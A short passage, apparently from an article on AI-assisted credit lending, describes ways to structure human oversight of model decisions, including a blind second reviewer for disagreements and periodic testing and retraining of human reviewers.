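Until results improve, the lender could require a second signature for overrides or change how people and the model work together. Berger and colleagues used existing data to test one such arrangement, in which a person and the AI decide separately and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer makes the final decision. This was about four percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases. In credit, that person would need any extra information the first reviewer had found, such as the car buyer's contract.

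Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that testing people's performance takes far more money and expertise than completing a checklist. They suggest using such tests where a checklist leaves doubt, and say it isn't clear how often to repeat the tests. The introduction of a new model is an obvious time to retest reviewers, as well as to retrain them.
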